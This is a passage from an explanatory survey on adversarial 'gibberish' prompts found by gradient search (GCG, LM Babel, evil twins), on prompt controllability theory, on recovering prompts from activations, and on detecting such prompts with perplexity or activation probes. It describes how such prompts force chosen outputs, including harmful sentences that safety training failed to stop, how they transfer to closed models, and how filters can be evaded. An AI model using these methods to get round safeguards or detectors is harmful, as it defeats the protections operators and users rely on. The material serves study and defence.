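To make optimised gibberish, someone chooses an output and uses a search program to look for a prompt that produces it. This gives them more control than repeating one word many times, which can make a model drift into unrelated text that the user can't choose. The optimised prompts usually look like a jumble of word pieces, punctuation and scraps of computer code. Cherepanova and Zou (2024) call them "LM Babel" in *Talking Nonsense*. In reply to one such prompt, a chat model wrote, word for word, a sentence they had chosen about Hennepin Avenue in Minneapolis.

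### How a search picks tokens

The program scores each prompt by how likely it makes the chosen output, or target:

loss = −log p(target | prompt)

If a target has three tokens and a prompt gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole target has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. A lower loss means a more likely target.

Trying every prompt is impossible. Even changing one token of a 20-token prompt allows about 640,000 alternatives if the vocabulary has 32,000 entries. As in the search for glitch tokens, the program uses a gradient to narrow these down. Here, the gradient g is that of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position. If a token with embedding b replaces one with embedding a, the loss should change by roughly (b − a)·g. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current token is "hen" with embedding (1, 0), and g is (0.5, −1).

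| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lake | (0, 1) | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| fog | (2, 1) | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| tin | (1, −1) | +1.0 | not tested |

The estimate is reliable only for tiny changes to an embedding, but a swap replaces the whole embedding with another. The program therefore runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, here "fog". It then repeats the process from the new prompt. Andy Zou and colleagues published this method in 2023 as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Computing the gradient requires the model's weights.

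### Why the result is unreadable

Nothing in this loss rewards grammar or sense. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that this omission produces the gibberish. Many different prompts make a given answer likely, and few of them are sentences. They add a second term for how likely the prompt itself is as text:

loss = −log p(answer | prompt) − log p(prompt)

Suppose a readable question gives the answer a probability of 0.2 and has a probability of 10⁻¹² as text, while a gibberish string gives the answer a probability of 0.9 but has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ as text. The original loss is lower, and therefore better, for the gibberish (0.11) than for the question (1.61). With the extra term, the loss is lower for the question (29.2) than for the gibberish (92.2).

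Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested this on 371 trivia questions and their answers, using a Llama model with one billion weights. The standard search found prompts that made many answers far more likely than the real questions did. Adding the extra term to the search stopped this, but the prompts were still noticeably less fluent than real questions. A different procedure came closest to natural text. It starts from a question written by a model trained to work backwards from answers, then accepts or rejects random edits. So the missing term only partly explains the gibberish. A search that starts from random tokens and changes one at a time may never reach a sentence, even when the loss favours sentences.

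### What the searches could produce

Cherepanova and Zou tested the 7 and 13 billion weight versions of LLaMA2-Chat and Vicuna, a related model trained on conversations that users had shared. They used 800 target texts: 200 Wikipedia article openings, 200 news headlines, 200 first sentences of company emails and 200 harmful sentences. Each prompt had 20 tokens and succeeded if the model's reply, at temperature 0, included the exact target. The table gives the success rates for the harmless targets.

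| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

The harmful sentences were no harder to produce, which suggests that the models' safety training did not extend reliably to inputs of this kind.

Short targets were much easier to produce. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time with Vicuna-7B and 71% with LLaMA2-7B. Beyond 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% and 10% respectively. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly influences the start of the reply, since each later token also depends on what the model has already written. A longer target also has more tokens that the model could get wrong. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised LLaMA2-7B's success rate on the Wikipedia targets from 40%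 to 67%.

Targets with lower perplexity, meaning the model predicted them better, also seemed easier to elicit. The Wikipedia sentences had lower average perplexity than the emails and headlines, but there was no clear trend among individual texts, and a comparison of four collections is weak evidence. A better test used 60 statements about Harry Potter. The search succeeded for 66% of them on LLaMA2-7B, but for only 36% on a version of the model trained to forget the books, which gave them higher perplexity. When the targets were random tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time.

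Cherepanova and Zou compared the gibberish with a plain request, "Repeat this sentence:", followed by the target. Their average log probabilities imply that LLaMA2-7B typically gave each token of a Wikipedia target a probability of about 0.55 after the gibberish and 0.15 after the request. The request worked better on Vicuna-7B, with probabilities of about 0.77 after the gibberish and 0.91 after the request. Cherepanova and Zou think Vicuna's training for helpfulness may explain the difference. Another possibility is that LLaMA2 tends to begin with a remark such as "Sure, here it is", which would make the first word of the target unlikely.

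### The structure of LM Babel

The prompts had some structure. On average, about two of the 20 tokens came from the target, although prompts with more of these were not significantly more likely to succeed. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", which never appeared in the targets, and some prompts for headlines contained "news" or "title". Cherepanova and Zou also measured how uncertain each token is, given the one before it, and found values of 12.06 for natural prompts, 13.08 for the gibberish and 13.35 for random tokens. By this measure, the gibberish is more ordered than random tokens but much closer to them than to natural prompts.

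Cherepanova and Zou also compared the models' internal representations of the prompts, using UMAP to plot the last layer's activations at each prompt's final token on a flat map. The gibberish formed its own cluster in both LLaMA2 models, apart from natural prompts and random tokens, but lay between those two groups in the Vicuna models. Prompts from AutoPrompt, an older search method, fell in the same cluster as those from GCG, although AutoPrompt succeeded with only 15% of the Wikipedia targets on LLaMA2-7B, compared with 40% for GCG. UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the map is better evidence that the groups differ than of how far apart they are.

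Small edits usually broke the successful prompts. Removing or replacing one random token broke more than 70% of them (more than 80% for removal, according to the paper's introduction), and changing two or more broke over 90%. Reordering at least four tokens broke more than 95%. For the LLaMA2 models, deleting all the punctuation broke 97%.

### Similar answers, different internal activity

Activations can also show whether a model processes gibberish the way it processes ordinary language. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared three kinds of prompt for retrieving facts, such as which continent a place is on, in two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. People wrote the first kind, for example "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]". AutoPrompt found the second kind, which were five tokens long. Each prompt of the third kind consisted of five optimised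 vectors that matched no token in the vocabulary, so nobody could type it.

The machine-made prompts worked better than the human ones. OPT-1.3b gave the right answer 28.8% of the time with the human prompts, 46.1% with the machine-made token prompts, and 58.0% with the vectors. The token prompts had an average perplexity of about 30,300, compared with 400 for the human prompts. The model therefore did better with text unlike anything it was likely to have seen, although people often expect models to do best with familiar text.

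Kervadec and colleagues then recorded which units in the MLP layers each prompt activated. They calculated the overlap between two prompts by dividing the number of units both activated by the number at least one activated. If two prompts each activate 100 units and share 30, the overlap is 30/170, or about 18%. Overlaps ranged from 33% to 66% for prompts of the same kind and from 13% to 26% for prompts of different kinds.

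Differences in answers do little to explain why human prompts and machine-made token prompts activated different units. If they were the reason, a human prompt and a machine-made one that agreed on more answers should also share more units. The correlation between agreement and shared units was only 0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger, compared with 0.53 to 0.66 among prompts of the same kind. A model can therefore reach the same answer by different internal routes, so we cannot tell from matching answers whether two prompts activate the same units.

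Kervadec and colleagues tentatively conclude that only human prompts use properly linguistic units. The units most typical of human prompts responded mainly to ordinary words, while those most typical of machine-made prompts often responded to code or unusual characters. But only four units in each model met the criteria for machine-made token prompts, so the evidence for those prompts is weak. They also ran the searches on untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, where the token prompts almost never produced a right answer. The routes these prompts take through the model must therefore come from training, even though the training text probably contained nothing like them.

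### Noise or usable meaning

Researchers disagree about whether optimised gibberish carries meaning that a model can use or is noise that happens to push the model towards an output. If it carries meaning, some of its tokens should relate to the output, and changing them should change the reply in a sensible way. If it is noise, small changes should stop it working, and it should work only on the model used in the search. Cherepanova and Zou found evidence for both views, since their prompts were fragile but contained words such as "wiki".

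Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for gibberish that reproduces the whole range of replies to an ordinary prompt. They took 100 instructions, had Vicuna-7B write 100 replies to each, and searched for another prompt that made those replies as likely as possible. They called the result an "evil twin" and measured how far it differed from the original with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

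divergence = average of [ log p(reply | original) − log p(reply | twin) ]

The average is over replies to the original prompt, and zero would mean that the two prompts produce the same distribution of replies. As a baseline, Melamed and colleagues showed GPT-4 the replies and asked it to guess the prompt. For "Describe the star formation process.", GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3, compared with 4.4 for a garbled twin. On average, a reply was therefore about 80 times less likely after the twin than after the original, and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's question.

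The twin had a lower divergence than GPT-4's guess for 92% of the instructions when the search started from that guess, but for only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. These comparisons don't show that the model understood the twin better than the readable question, because the search directly minimised the divergence, which depends on the exact wording of the replies. A good paraphrase can prompt an equally good answer in different words and still score badly.

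Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined the individual tokens in gibberish prompts. They took passages from Wikipedia, recorded how Pythia-6.9B continued them, and searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuation. They found 208. In 73% of these, they could delete at least one token without changing the continuation, and overall about a fifth of the tokens were unnecessary. The last token was almost always essential, probably because it had to lead naturally into the first word of the continuation. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens within the prompts never occurred in the model's training data, but the pair formed by the last token and the start of the continuation was about as common as pairs in normal text.

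They next replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one replacement that left the continuation unchanged. Half had 15 or fewer, and these replacements tended to be related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Other tokens had hundreds of unrelated replacements and seemed to serve only as filler. Sometimes a replacement changed the continuation in an intelligible way, but this was rare. For example, when "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one prompt, the continuation referred to the largest city in Canada instead of the largest city in Arizona. Only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In 59% of these, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

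Rakotonirina and colleagues found similar patterns in the original Wikipedia passages. They could remove an average of 61% of the tokens without changing the continuation, and the last token again mattered most. This is some evidence that models process gibberish partly the way they process ordinary text, although Kervadec and colleagues found that gibberish activates different units than ordinary text does.

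These deletions are consistent with the fragility that Cherepanova and Zou reported. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried every token and removed one that was unnecessary, whereas Cherepanova and Zou removed tokens at random. If only about a fifth of the tokens are unnecessary, a random deletion should break most prompts. The share also depends on the model. For OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only instruction-trained model that Rakotonirina and colleagues studied, only 27% of the prompts had any token that could be removed.

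The order of the tokens also mattered. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all the tokens except the last, the continuations had almost nothing in common with the originals. When Melamed and colleagues shuffled theirs, the twins were less sensitive to order than the original instructions in Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma, but more sensitive in Mistral. Melamed and colleagues also expected the model to ignore many of the twins' tokens, and tested this by replacing tokens with a marker for unknown text. This usually disrupted the twins more than it disrupted the original instructions. However, the marker is itself an unusual token, so the test may underestimate how many tokens an ordinary word could replace.

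### Strings made to preserve meaning

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the strongest case that optimised gibberish carries meaning models can use. Their search started with a sentence whose words they had shuffled and mixed with exclamation marks, then changed tokens until two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, were as likely as possible to reconstruct the original sentence. They gave the resulting strings to other models as background text, followed by ordinary questions about the content. Some texts described invented things, so models couldn't answer from memory, and others were simple mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy with the original, shuffled and optimised texts.

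| Model | Invented facts: original / shuffled / optimised | Mathematics: original / shuffled / optimised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B (used in the search) | 89% / 55% / 93% | 85% / 20% / 42% |
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 96% / 40% / 86% | 63% / 12% / 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% / 29% / 63% | 58% / 18% / 50% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% / 73% / 93% | 100% / 38% / 75% |
| GPT-4o | 98% / 61% / 88% | 95% / 25% / 53% |

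The optimised text beat the shuffled text in every case, so the search added something that several models could use. But the shuffled words alone were often enough for the invented facts, where an answer counted as correct if it contained the right keyword. The mathematics problems are a better test because the model has to work out how the numbers relate. On those problems, every model in the table except Llama-3-8B lost much more accuracy.

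Duan and colleagues found that the tokens with the largest effect on the model's final activations tended to be ones from the original sentence. The activations for the optimised text also became much closer to those for the original once the model had processed the question. This suggests that the model picks out familiar words and uses the question to infer how they fit together. Performance fell significantly when the researchers banned the original words from the strings. The results are therefore better evidence that models can recover meaning from badly damaged text than that they share a hidden language.

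They also trained base models on 1,000 instructions with good answers, after replacing the instructions with optimised versions. On a broad set of tests, Llama-3-70B scored 74.8% after this training, 76.0% after training on the readable instructions, and 63.1% when the instructions were empty. For Llama-3-8B, the scores were 54.7%, 55.7% and 51.6%. The larger model clearly learned something from the optimised instructions, while the smaller one learned mostly from the answers.

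Part of the disagreement arises because the studies used different kinds of strings. Duan and colleagues searched for strings that preserve a sentence's meaning, so it is unsurprising that their strings carry meaning. Cherepanova and Zou searched for any string that produced one exact reply from one model, and found prompts that were much harder to interpret. The evidence suggests that some tokens carry rough meaning, some are filler, and others matter for reasons nobody has identified.

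### Transfer between models

If a string also works on models that weren't used in the search, its effect cannot depend only on accidents in one model's weights. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins found with Vicuna to 14 models and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply answered the original instruction. Vicuna-7B got the top rating for 71 of the twins, Google's Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. However, the searches started from GPT-4's readable guesses, and many of the twins still contained the main words of the instruction. Words such as "aerate" and "soil" could have been enough on their own to produce a good answer. Melamed and colleagues don't report a baseline with only the surviving words, which would show how much the rest of each string contributed.

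They also tested twins that started from arbitrary tokens, using Pythia models of different sizes. Twins found with larger models worked very well on smaller ones, but twins found with smaller models worked less well on larger ones. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text in the same order, so they are more alike than models from different companies. The best evidence of transfer therefore comes from strings with recognisable words, and it doesn't show how often gibberish that forces an exact sentence would work on an unrelated model. The newest models in these transfer tests date from 2024.

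Even partial transfer affects who can control a model, because someone who cannot compute gradients for a closed model can run the search on an open one and try the resulting prompts on the closed one.

### Detecting the prompts

The simplest way to detect optimised gibberish is to flag inputs with high perplexity. Cherepanova and Zou reported figures that correspond to an average perplexity of about 124,000 for their prompts, 105,000 for random tokens and 60 for natural prompts. The reported spread is small enough that a threshold of about 3,000 should separate almost all the gibberish from the natural prompts. It would also flag random tokens that have no particular effect.

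Real messages are messier than the natural prompts in this comparison. They can include serial numbers, telephone numbers, error logs and text in languages the model knows poorly, all of which can have high perplexity. Cherepanova and Zou do not report how often a filter would block such messages. Even a low rate could mean that most blocked messages are ordinary, because optimised gibberish is presumably rare. For example, if 10 in a million messages are gibberish, a filter that catches them all but also blocks one ordinary message in 1,000 will block about 1,000 ordinary messages along with the 10 gibberish ones.

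A filter can also miss gibberish inside a longer message. If a message contains 20 tokens of gibberish and 480 ordinary ones, the figures above give it an overall perplexity of about 82, which is unremarkable. Measuring short stretches separately would solve this but would make false alarms from telephone numbers more likely. Prompts like those of Nando Tezoh and colleagues would probably pass either way, since their search produces text with low perplexity, but a person could read them.

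An operator could also edit messages instead of blocking them. Cherepanova and Zou suggest removing punctuation, which disabled almost all of their LLaMA2 prompts. Removing it would also damage code and some ordinary sentences, and someone who knew about this defence could search for a prompt without punctuation.

Activations offer another way to detect these prompts. Kervadec and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the MLP units and tested them on held-out tasks. The classifiers distinguished human prompts from machine-made ones at every layer with accuracy well above chance, using less than 1% of the units. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, likewise found that small subsets of activations clearly separate optimised prompts from natural ones in several families of instruction-trained models. They report that the optimised prompts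 consist mainly of punctuation and relatively rare nouns.

A detector based on activations could also raise false alarms. The human prompts in the experiments by Kervadec and colleagues were short, well-formed statements of fact, and some of the units typical of machine-made prompts respond to code. A classifier trained to separate these two kinds of prompt might therefore mistake a programmer's question for a machine-made prompt. Testing it on code, tables and misspelt messages would show how often it makes such mistakes. Most operators of commercial models also lack the access to activations that such a detector requires.

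### Control without an explanation

A person can use a search program to control a model's output without understanding the resulting prompt, because the program needs only the target, the gradients and the measured loss. Once the search succeeds, the person can run the prompt again at temperature 0 and expect the same reply, apart from small rounding differences. But this applies only to that prompt on that model. The person cannot predict whether a search for a new target will succeed, which token can be removed without breaking the prompt, or what the model will write if that token changes.

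People can partly interpret such a prompt after seeing what it does. In the study by Rakotonirina and colleagues, four researchers saw prompts with their continuations and marked the tokens that seemed important. The marked tokens had a median of 2 working replacements, compared with 15 for the others, so the researchers' judgements had some value. The study did not test whether anyone could predict a continuation from the prompt alone.

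Researchers have not yet been able to explain these prompts by looking inside the model. Kervadec and colleagues could identify the units that a prompt activated and tell from them that a machine had made the prompt. But they wrote that they did not know how units associated with punctuation and special characters help to retrieve the right continent, or how the search finds prompts that use those units. An operator who finds one of these prompts in a log can run it to see the output, but cannot reliably predict the output from the text.

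## How many outputs a short prompt can force

A search program that finds a prompt for one chosen output does not show how many other outputs prompts can produce. Engineers use control theory to answer this kind of question about machines, working out which states they can bring a machine to with the inputs they have, such as which courses a rudder can hold in a given wind. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied control theory to prompting.

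### Prompting as a control problem

The system is a language model Σ = (V, P), where V is the vocabulary and P gives the probability of each next token. The state is the sequence of tokens so far, including a text x₀ that the person trying to control the model cannot change, such as a user's message. The control input u is a string of tokens that this person chooses freely, and the output y is what the model writes next. Bhargava and colleagues put u before x₀, where an operator's system prompt would go, and assume greedy decoding, so each u leads to exactly one continuation.

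An output is reachable from x₀ if at least one control input makes the model write it. (Writing y into the text oneself doesn't count.) With at most k control tokens, the reachable set is

Rₖ(x₀) = { y : some u of at most k tokens makes the model continue u + x₀ with y }

Suppose x₀ is "the hen" and there are only three possible control tokens. If "Yesterday" and "Often" both lead to "sat" and "Tomorrow" leads to "will", then R₁ contains "sat" and "will", and no single token can force "flew".

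A model would be fully controllable if every output were reachable from every x₀, which nobody can check. Bhargava and colleagues therefore use a statistical measure. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset of pairs (x₀, y) if

Pr( y is not in Rₖ(x₀) ) ≤ ε

For example, if k = 10 and ε = 0.03, a prompt of ten tokens or fewer exists for at least 97% of the pairs.

An earlier analysis by Soatto and colleagues found that every meaning is reachable in theory, but perhaps with negligible probability, according to the summary in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025). Soatto and colleagues considered only meaningful sentences, because a model that receives gibberish "operates out of distribution, which does not allow predicting the reachable set". Bhargava and colleagues allow meaningless inputs and outputs, but they estimate the reachable set by searching for prompts rather than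 predicting it.

### The limit in one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on what control tokens can do in a single attention layer. At each position in the fixed text, the layer outputs a weighted average of value vectors from both the fixed text and the control tokens. Control tokens can therefore change the output by drawing attention away from the fixed text and by adding their own value vectors.

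Let g be the sum of e^score over the fixed tokens, α the highest score that a control token can get, and C the greatest length that its value vector can have. Then k control tokens can draw at most k·e^α / (g + k·e^α) of the attention. Now take the output that the fixed text would give alone, and let Y⊥ be the part of it at right angles to the desired output. The control tokens have to cancel this part, and they cannot do so if

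length of Y⊥ > k × e^α × C / g

Suppose the fixed text alone gives (1, 2) and the desired output is (0.5, 0), so the part to cancel has length 2. If g = 10, e^α = 2 and C = 1, the right-hand side is 0.2k, which is less than 2 when k is below 10, so no prompt of fewer than ten tokens can force the desired output.

| Control tokens | Largest share of attention | Left to cancel | Most they can cancel |
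| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Ten tokens are barely enough to cancel the unwanted part, and with all their effect spent on that, the first number is 0.33 instead of 0.5. Reaching (0.5, 0) takes at least 11 tokens, and 11 are enough only if tokens with the ideal vectors exist. The inequality can therefore rule out an output but can't show that a prompt can produce it.

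The limit grows in proportion to k, so longer prompts can do more. It shrinks as g grows, so a fixed text that attracts strong attention is harder to override. (One remark in the paper's appendix suggests that a larger g may make outputs easier to reach, which contradicts the inequality.)

The limit is probably loose for real models, because α is calculated as if queries and keys lined up perfectly. If the highest possible score in the example were 10, e^α would be about 22,000 and the inequality would not rule out even a single control token. The proof also leaves out the MLPs and the interaction of many layers, which Bhargava and colleagues call an open problem. It helps explain why prompt length matters, but an operator can't use it to work out which words a prompt could force a whole model to produce.

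### Forcing the next token

Bhargava and colleagues tested what prompts can do in whole models. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make the model produce a chosen next token. For the longer prompts they used GCG, the gradient-guided search that has produced much optimised gibberish. The table shows how often they succeeded with three kinds of target token.

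| Model | The token that really came next | One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | A token from anywhere in the likelihood ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7b | 98.6% | 85.5% | not tested |
| Falcon-7b | 97.2% | 89.4% | 46.4% |
| Falcon-40b | 97.0% | 85.7% | not tested |

The true next token is the easiest target, because it was presumably often the model's first choice before the search began. The second column is more informative, but it is based on only 25 passages (ten for Falcon-40b), each with 75 targets. The last column is based on 616 pairs.

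Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after four or fewer control tokens. Tokens that were already very likely never needed a long prompt, but otherwise a token's initial probability poorly predicted how many control tokens it needed. An operator therefore can't assume that a very unlikely word will be hard to force.

All these percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. The share of failed searches fell roughly exponentially as the prompt grew from one token to ten, and nobody knows whether this trend continues for longer prompts.

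"Forcing" a token here only means making it the model's most probable next token. A token can be the most probable with a probability of 0.1, but a system that samples at temperature 1 will then pick it one time in ten on average.

### From one token to a long answer

Controlling a long answer is much harder than forcing one token. A prompt that makes a model begin with "No" could lead to "No problem" or to a refusal. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to later work, but counting the possible prompts gives an upper limit. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 entries, or 2¹⁶, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ prompts of ten tokens. With greedy decoding, each prompt produces one continuation of a given text. There are 2¹⁷⁶ possible answers of 11 tokens, so ten-token prompts can force at most one in 65,536 of them. For answers of 20 tokens, the share is at most about one in 10⁴⁸.

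Nearly all of these sequences are junk, so the count does not rule out prompts that force most sensible answers of that length. Whether such prompts exist has to be tested by experiment, and Cherepanova and Zou's searches succeeded much less often for longer target sentences.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, apply a similar count to a stronger kind of control, in which the prompt consists of freely chosen vectors instead of tokens. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a model can distinguish only a finite number of vectors. If each vector has d entries and the model can distinguish b values of each entry, then m vectors can produce at most b^(dm) different outputs. Some outputs of n tokens must therefore be unreachable once

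n > m × d × ln b / ln |V|

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With d = 1,000, b = 256 and a vocabulary of 65,536, the threshold is 500 output tokens per vector. Beyond it, each extra token divides the largest possible reachable share by 65,536.

Meyer and colleagues tested this on small open models from four families by optimising one to five vectors to make the model produce book passages or strings of random tokens. For a given number of vectors, nearly every search succeeded for outputs up to a certain length, and the success rate dropped sharply beyond it. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the model they report in most detail, this length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors and was longer for book passages than for random strings.

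The formula predicts the pattern better than the lengths themselves. According to the paper's abstract, its predictions are within a factor of 10 of the measurements, but in the detailed results the basic version overestimates the growth in length by factors of 7.8 to 20.4. The best refinement still overestimates it by factors of 4.6 to 10.8.

Meyer and colleagues also argue, under a stronger assumption about precision, that most sufficiently long outputs are unreachable with prompts of any length. As evidence, they trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and found that accuracy fell sharply on longer strings. This is weak evidence, because the models may not have learned to copy strings longer than those in their training, and a string that a model fails to copy may still be reachable with a different prompt.

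*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines whether the building blocks of neural networks are surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. Its results don't show that a short prompt can force every output, because it treats inputs and outputs as continuous vectors. A vector of unlimited precision can hold any amount of information, whereas a user can type only a limited number of different ten-token prompts.

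### Controlling a property of the reply

Most operators want a reply that is short, polite or in the right format, rather than an exact sentence. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines reachable sets for measurable properties of a reply, such as its length or formality. A value is in the controllable set if requests can produce it from nearly every opening of a conversation (at least 90% in the paper's experiments).

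They estimate these sets by sampling, without looking inside the model. If a property has N possible values, a tester who wants to find every value that turns up with probability at least p, with a risk of at most δ of missing one, needs at least N samples and at least

m = ln(δ / N) / ln(1 − p)

With ten values and both p and δ at 0.05, this comes to 104 samples. The guarantee covers only the requests and openings that the tester sampled from, so another wording may still produce a value that never appeared.

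An optimised prompt is what the survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) calls open-loop control, because the person fixes it in advance and cannot correct it. Cheng and colleagues instead let the user correct the model. They asked three small open models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) for a story with a given formality between 0% and 100%. A separate program scored each story, and if the score was wrong, the next message gave the model that score and the one the user wanted.

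Without examples in the request, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3 and Gemma3 were fully controllable, but SmolLM3 still was not. Feedback often made a model overshoot. When asked for a formality of 96.31%, Qwen3 wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. After being told that this was too formal, it changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and then back to "at once". These replies were well within the experiment's tolerance of ten points, but the feedback did not bring them closer to the request.

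Success on one task did not predict success on another. Qwen3 was fully controllable for formality and for producing an even or odd number. But when Cheng and colleagues asked it for sentences with a given average word length, it could reliably reach only 7% of the range and often produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Gemma3 reached 61% of that range but was not fully controllable for even and odd numbers. SmolLM3 usually gave the kind of number requested, but from some openings it never produced one of the two kinds.

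A model can also produce the full range of outputs without following the user's requests. Two image generators produced every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the requested and actual levels was below 0.1. An operator needs to check both the range of outputs and how closely they match the requests.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is "fragile". This is fair for the models they tested, but the largest language model had only 14 billion weights, and control improved with size. Some of the tasks were also odd, such as writing a story that is 25.65% formal, which a person who had never seen the scoring program would struggle to do. The examples may have helped partly by showing the models how the scale works. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well the leading models of 2026 follow ordinary requests.

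### Recovering a prompt from activations

The counting arguments concern outputs, but prompts also differ inside the model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from prompts to the final layer's vector at the last token is almost surely injective, meaning that no two prompts give the same vector. This is surprising because several parts of a model discard information on their own. Normalisation, for example, gives (1, 2) and (2, 4) the same result.

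The proof is based on how the vectors depend on the model's weights. For example, a toy model with a single weight w might turn "hen" into 3w and "duck" into w² + 2. The two results are equal only if w² − 3w + 2 = 0, which means w is 1 or 2. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 1 or 2.

Real models have billions of weights, but Nikolaou and colleagues show that the difference between any two prompts' vectors is still a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. For each pair of prompts, they construct weights that produce different vectors, so the function isn't zero everywhere. A limited context window allows only finitely many pairs, so the weights that give any pair the same vector have zero probability in total. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent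 can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it onto a set with no volume.

The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. In each of six models, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the vectors for about 5 billion pairs of prompts drawn from text and code, and found no two identical. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.62 apart, and the threshold for a match was 0.000001.

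They also built a program, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its activations. It needs the model's weights and the vectors at every token position in one layer. Since the first vector depends only on the first token, the program tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 320,000 trials, whereas there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts. The program uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first, so in practice it tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position.

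SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small's activations, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. Ten of the prompts were random tokens, so recovery does not depend on the text making sense. Nikolaou and colleagues infer that companies should protect stored activations as carefully as users' messages. Recovering a prompt from the last vector alone should be possible in principle, but they leave designing an efficient method to future work.

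### Objections to the injectivity result

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to every layer but stresses that it describes an idealised model. Real weights take only finitely many values, so the probability of a collision is not exactly zero. The proof also doesn't cover common training methods such as clipping and low-precision updates. Von Strauss tested Llama-3 and Qwen models on up to 100,000 texts and found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights instead of the activations.

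Longer prompts also brought the hardest pairs closer together relative to the number of tokens that differed. Runs of one repeated word should be an extreme case. Yona and colleagues proved that the vector after many copies of a word approaches the vector for that word alone, so the vectors after 4,000 and 4,001 copies should be very close. The theorem implies that they still differ, but rounding could make them identical. Tests on samples of ordinary text and code would be unlikely to reveal this.

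*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues against calling language models "invertible". Strictly, a function is invertible only if every output comes from exactly one input, and a language model that accepts arbitrary vectors does not meet this standard. An input built from such vectors may look nothing like the original prompt even if it gives nearly the right activations. The paper acknowledges that models are invertible when inputs are restricted to real text, so the disagreement is mainly about definitions.

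### Why recovery is not prediction

Having a unique internal state for each prompt doesn't make the effect of a new prompt predictable. The theorem guarantees that "the hen" and "the hen the" produce different vectors, but it gives no way to predict either vector or the reply. SIPIT doesn't provide one either, since it has to run the model on every candidate it tries.

Different vectors can also produce the same reply. If one vector gives "sat" a score of 2 and "ran" a score of 1, and another gives them 1.9 and 1.2, greedy decoding picks "sat" both times. A third vector that differs only slightly from the second could rank "ran" first and change the rest of the reply. Injectivity is compatible with both cases, so we can't infer from it how sensitive a model is to wording.

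The result also doesn't help much with control. Someone who knew which final vector would start the desired reply would still have to search for a prompt whose vector comes close enough to it. Almost certainly no prompt would match the vector exactly, because prompts are finite in number and their vectors cover only a tiny part of the space of possible vectors.

A model may also fail to use information that its activations contain. If a glitch token's embedding differs from all others, the theorem applies to that token too, and a program like SIPIT could identify it from the activations, even though the model itself may be unable to repeat it.

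## Shuffled text and pure noise

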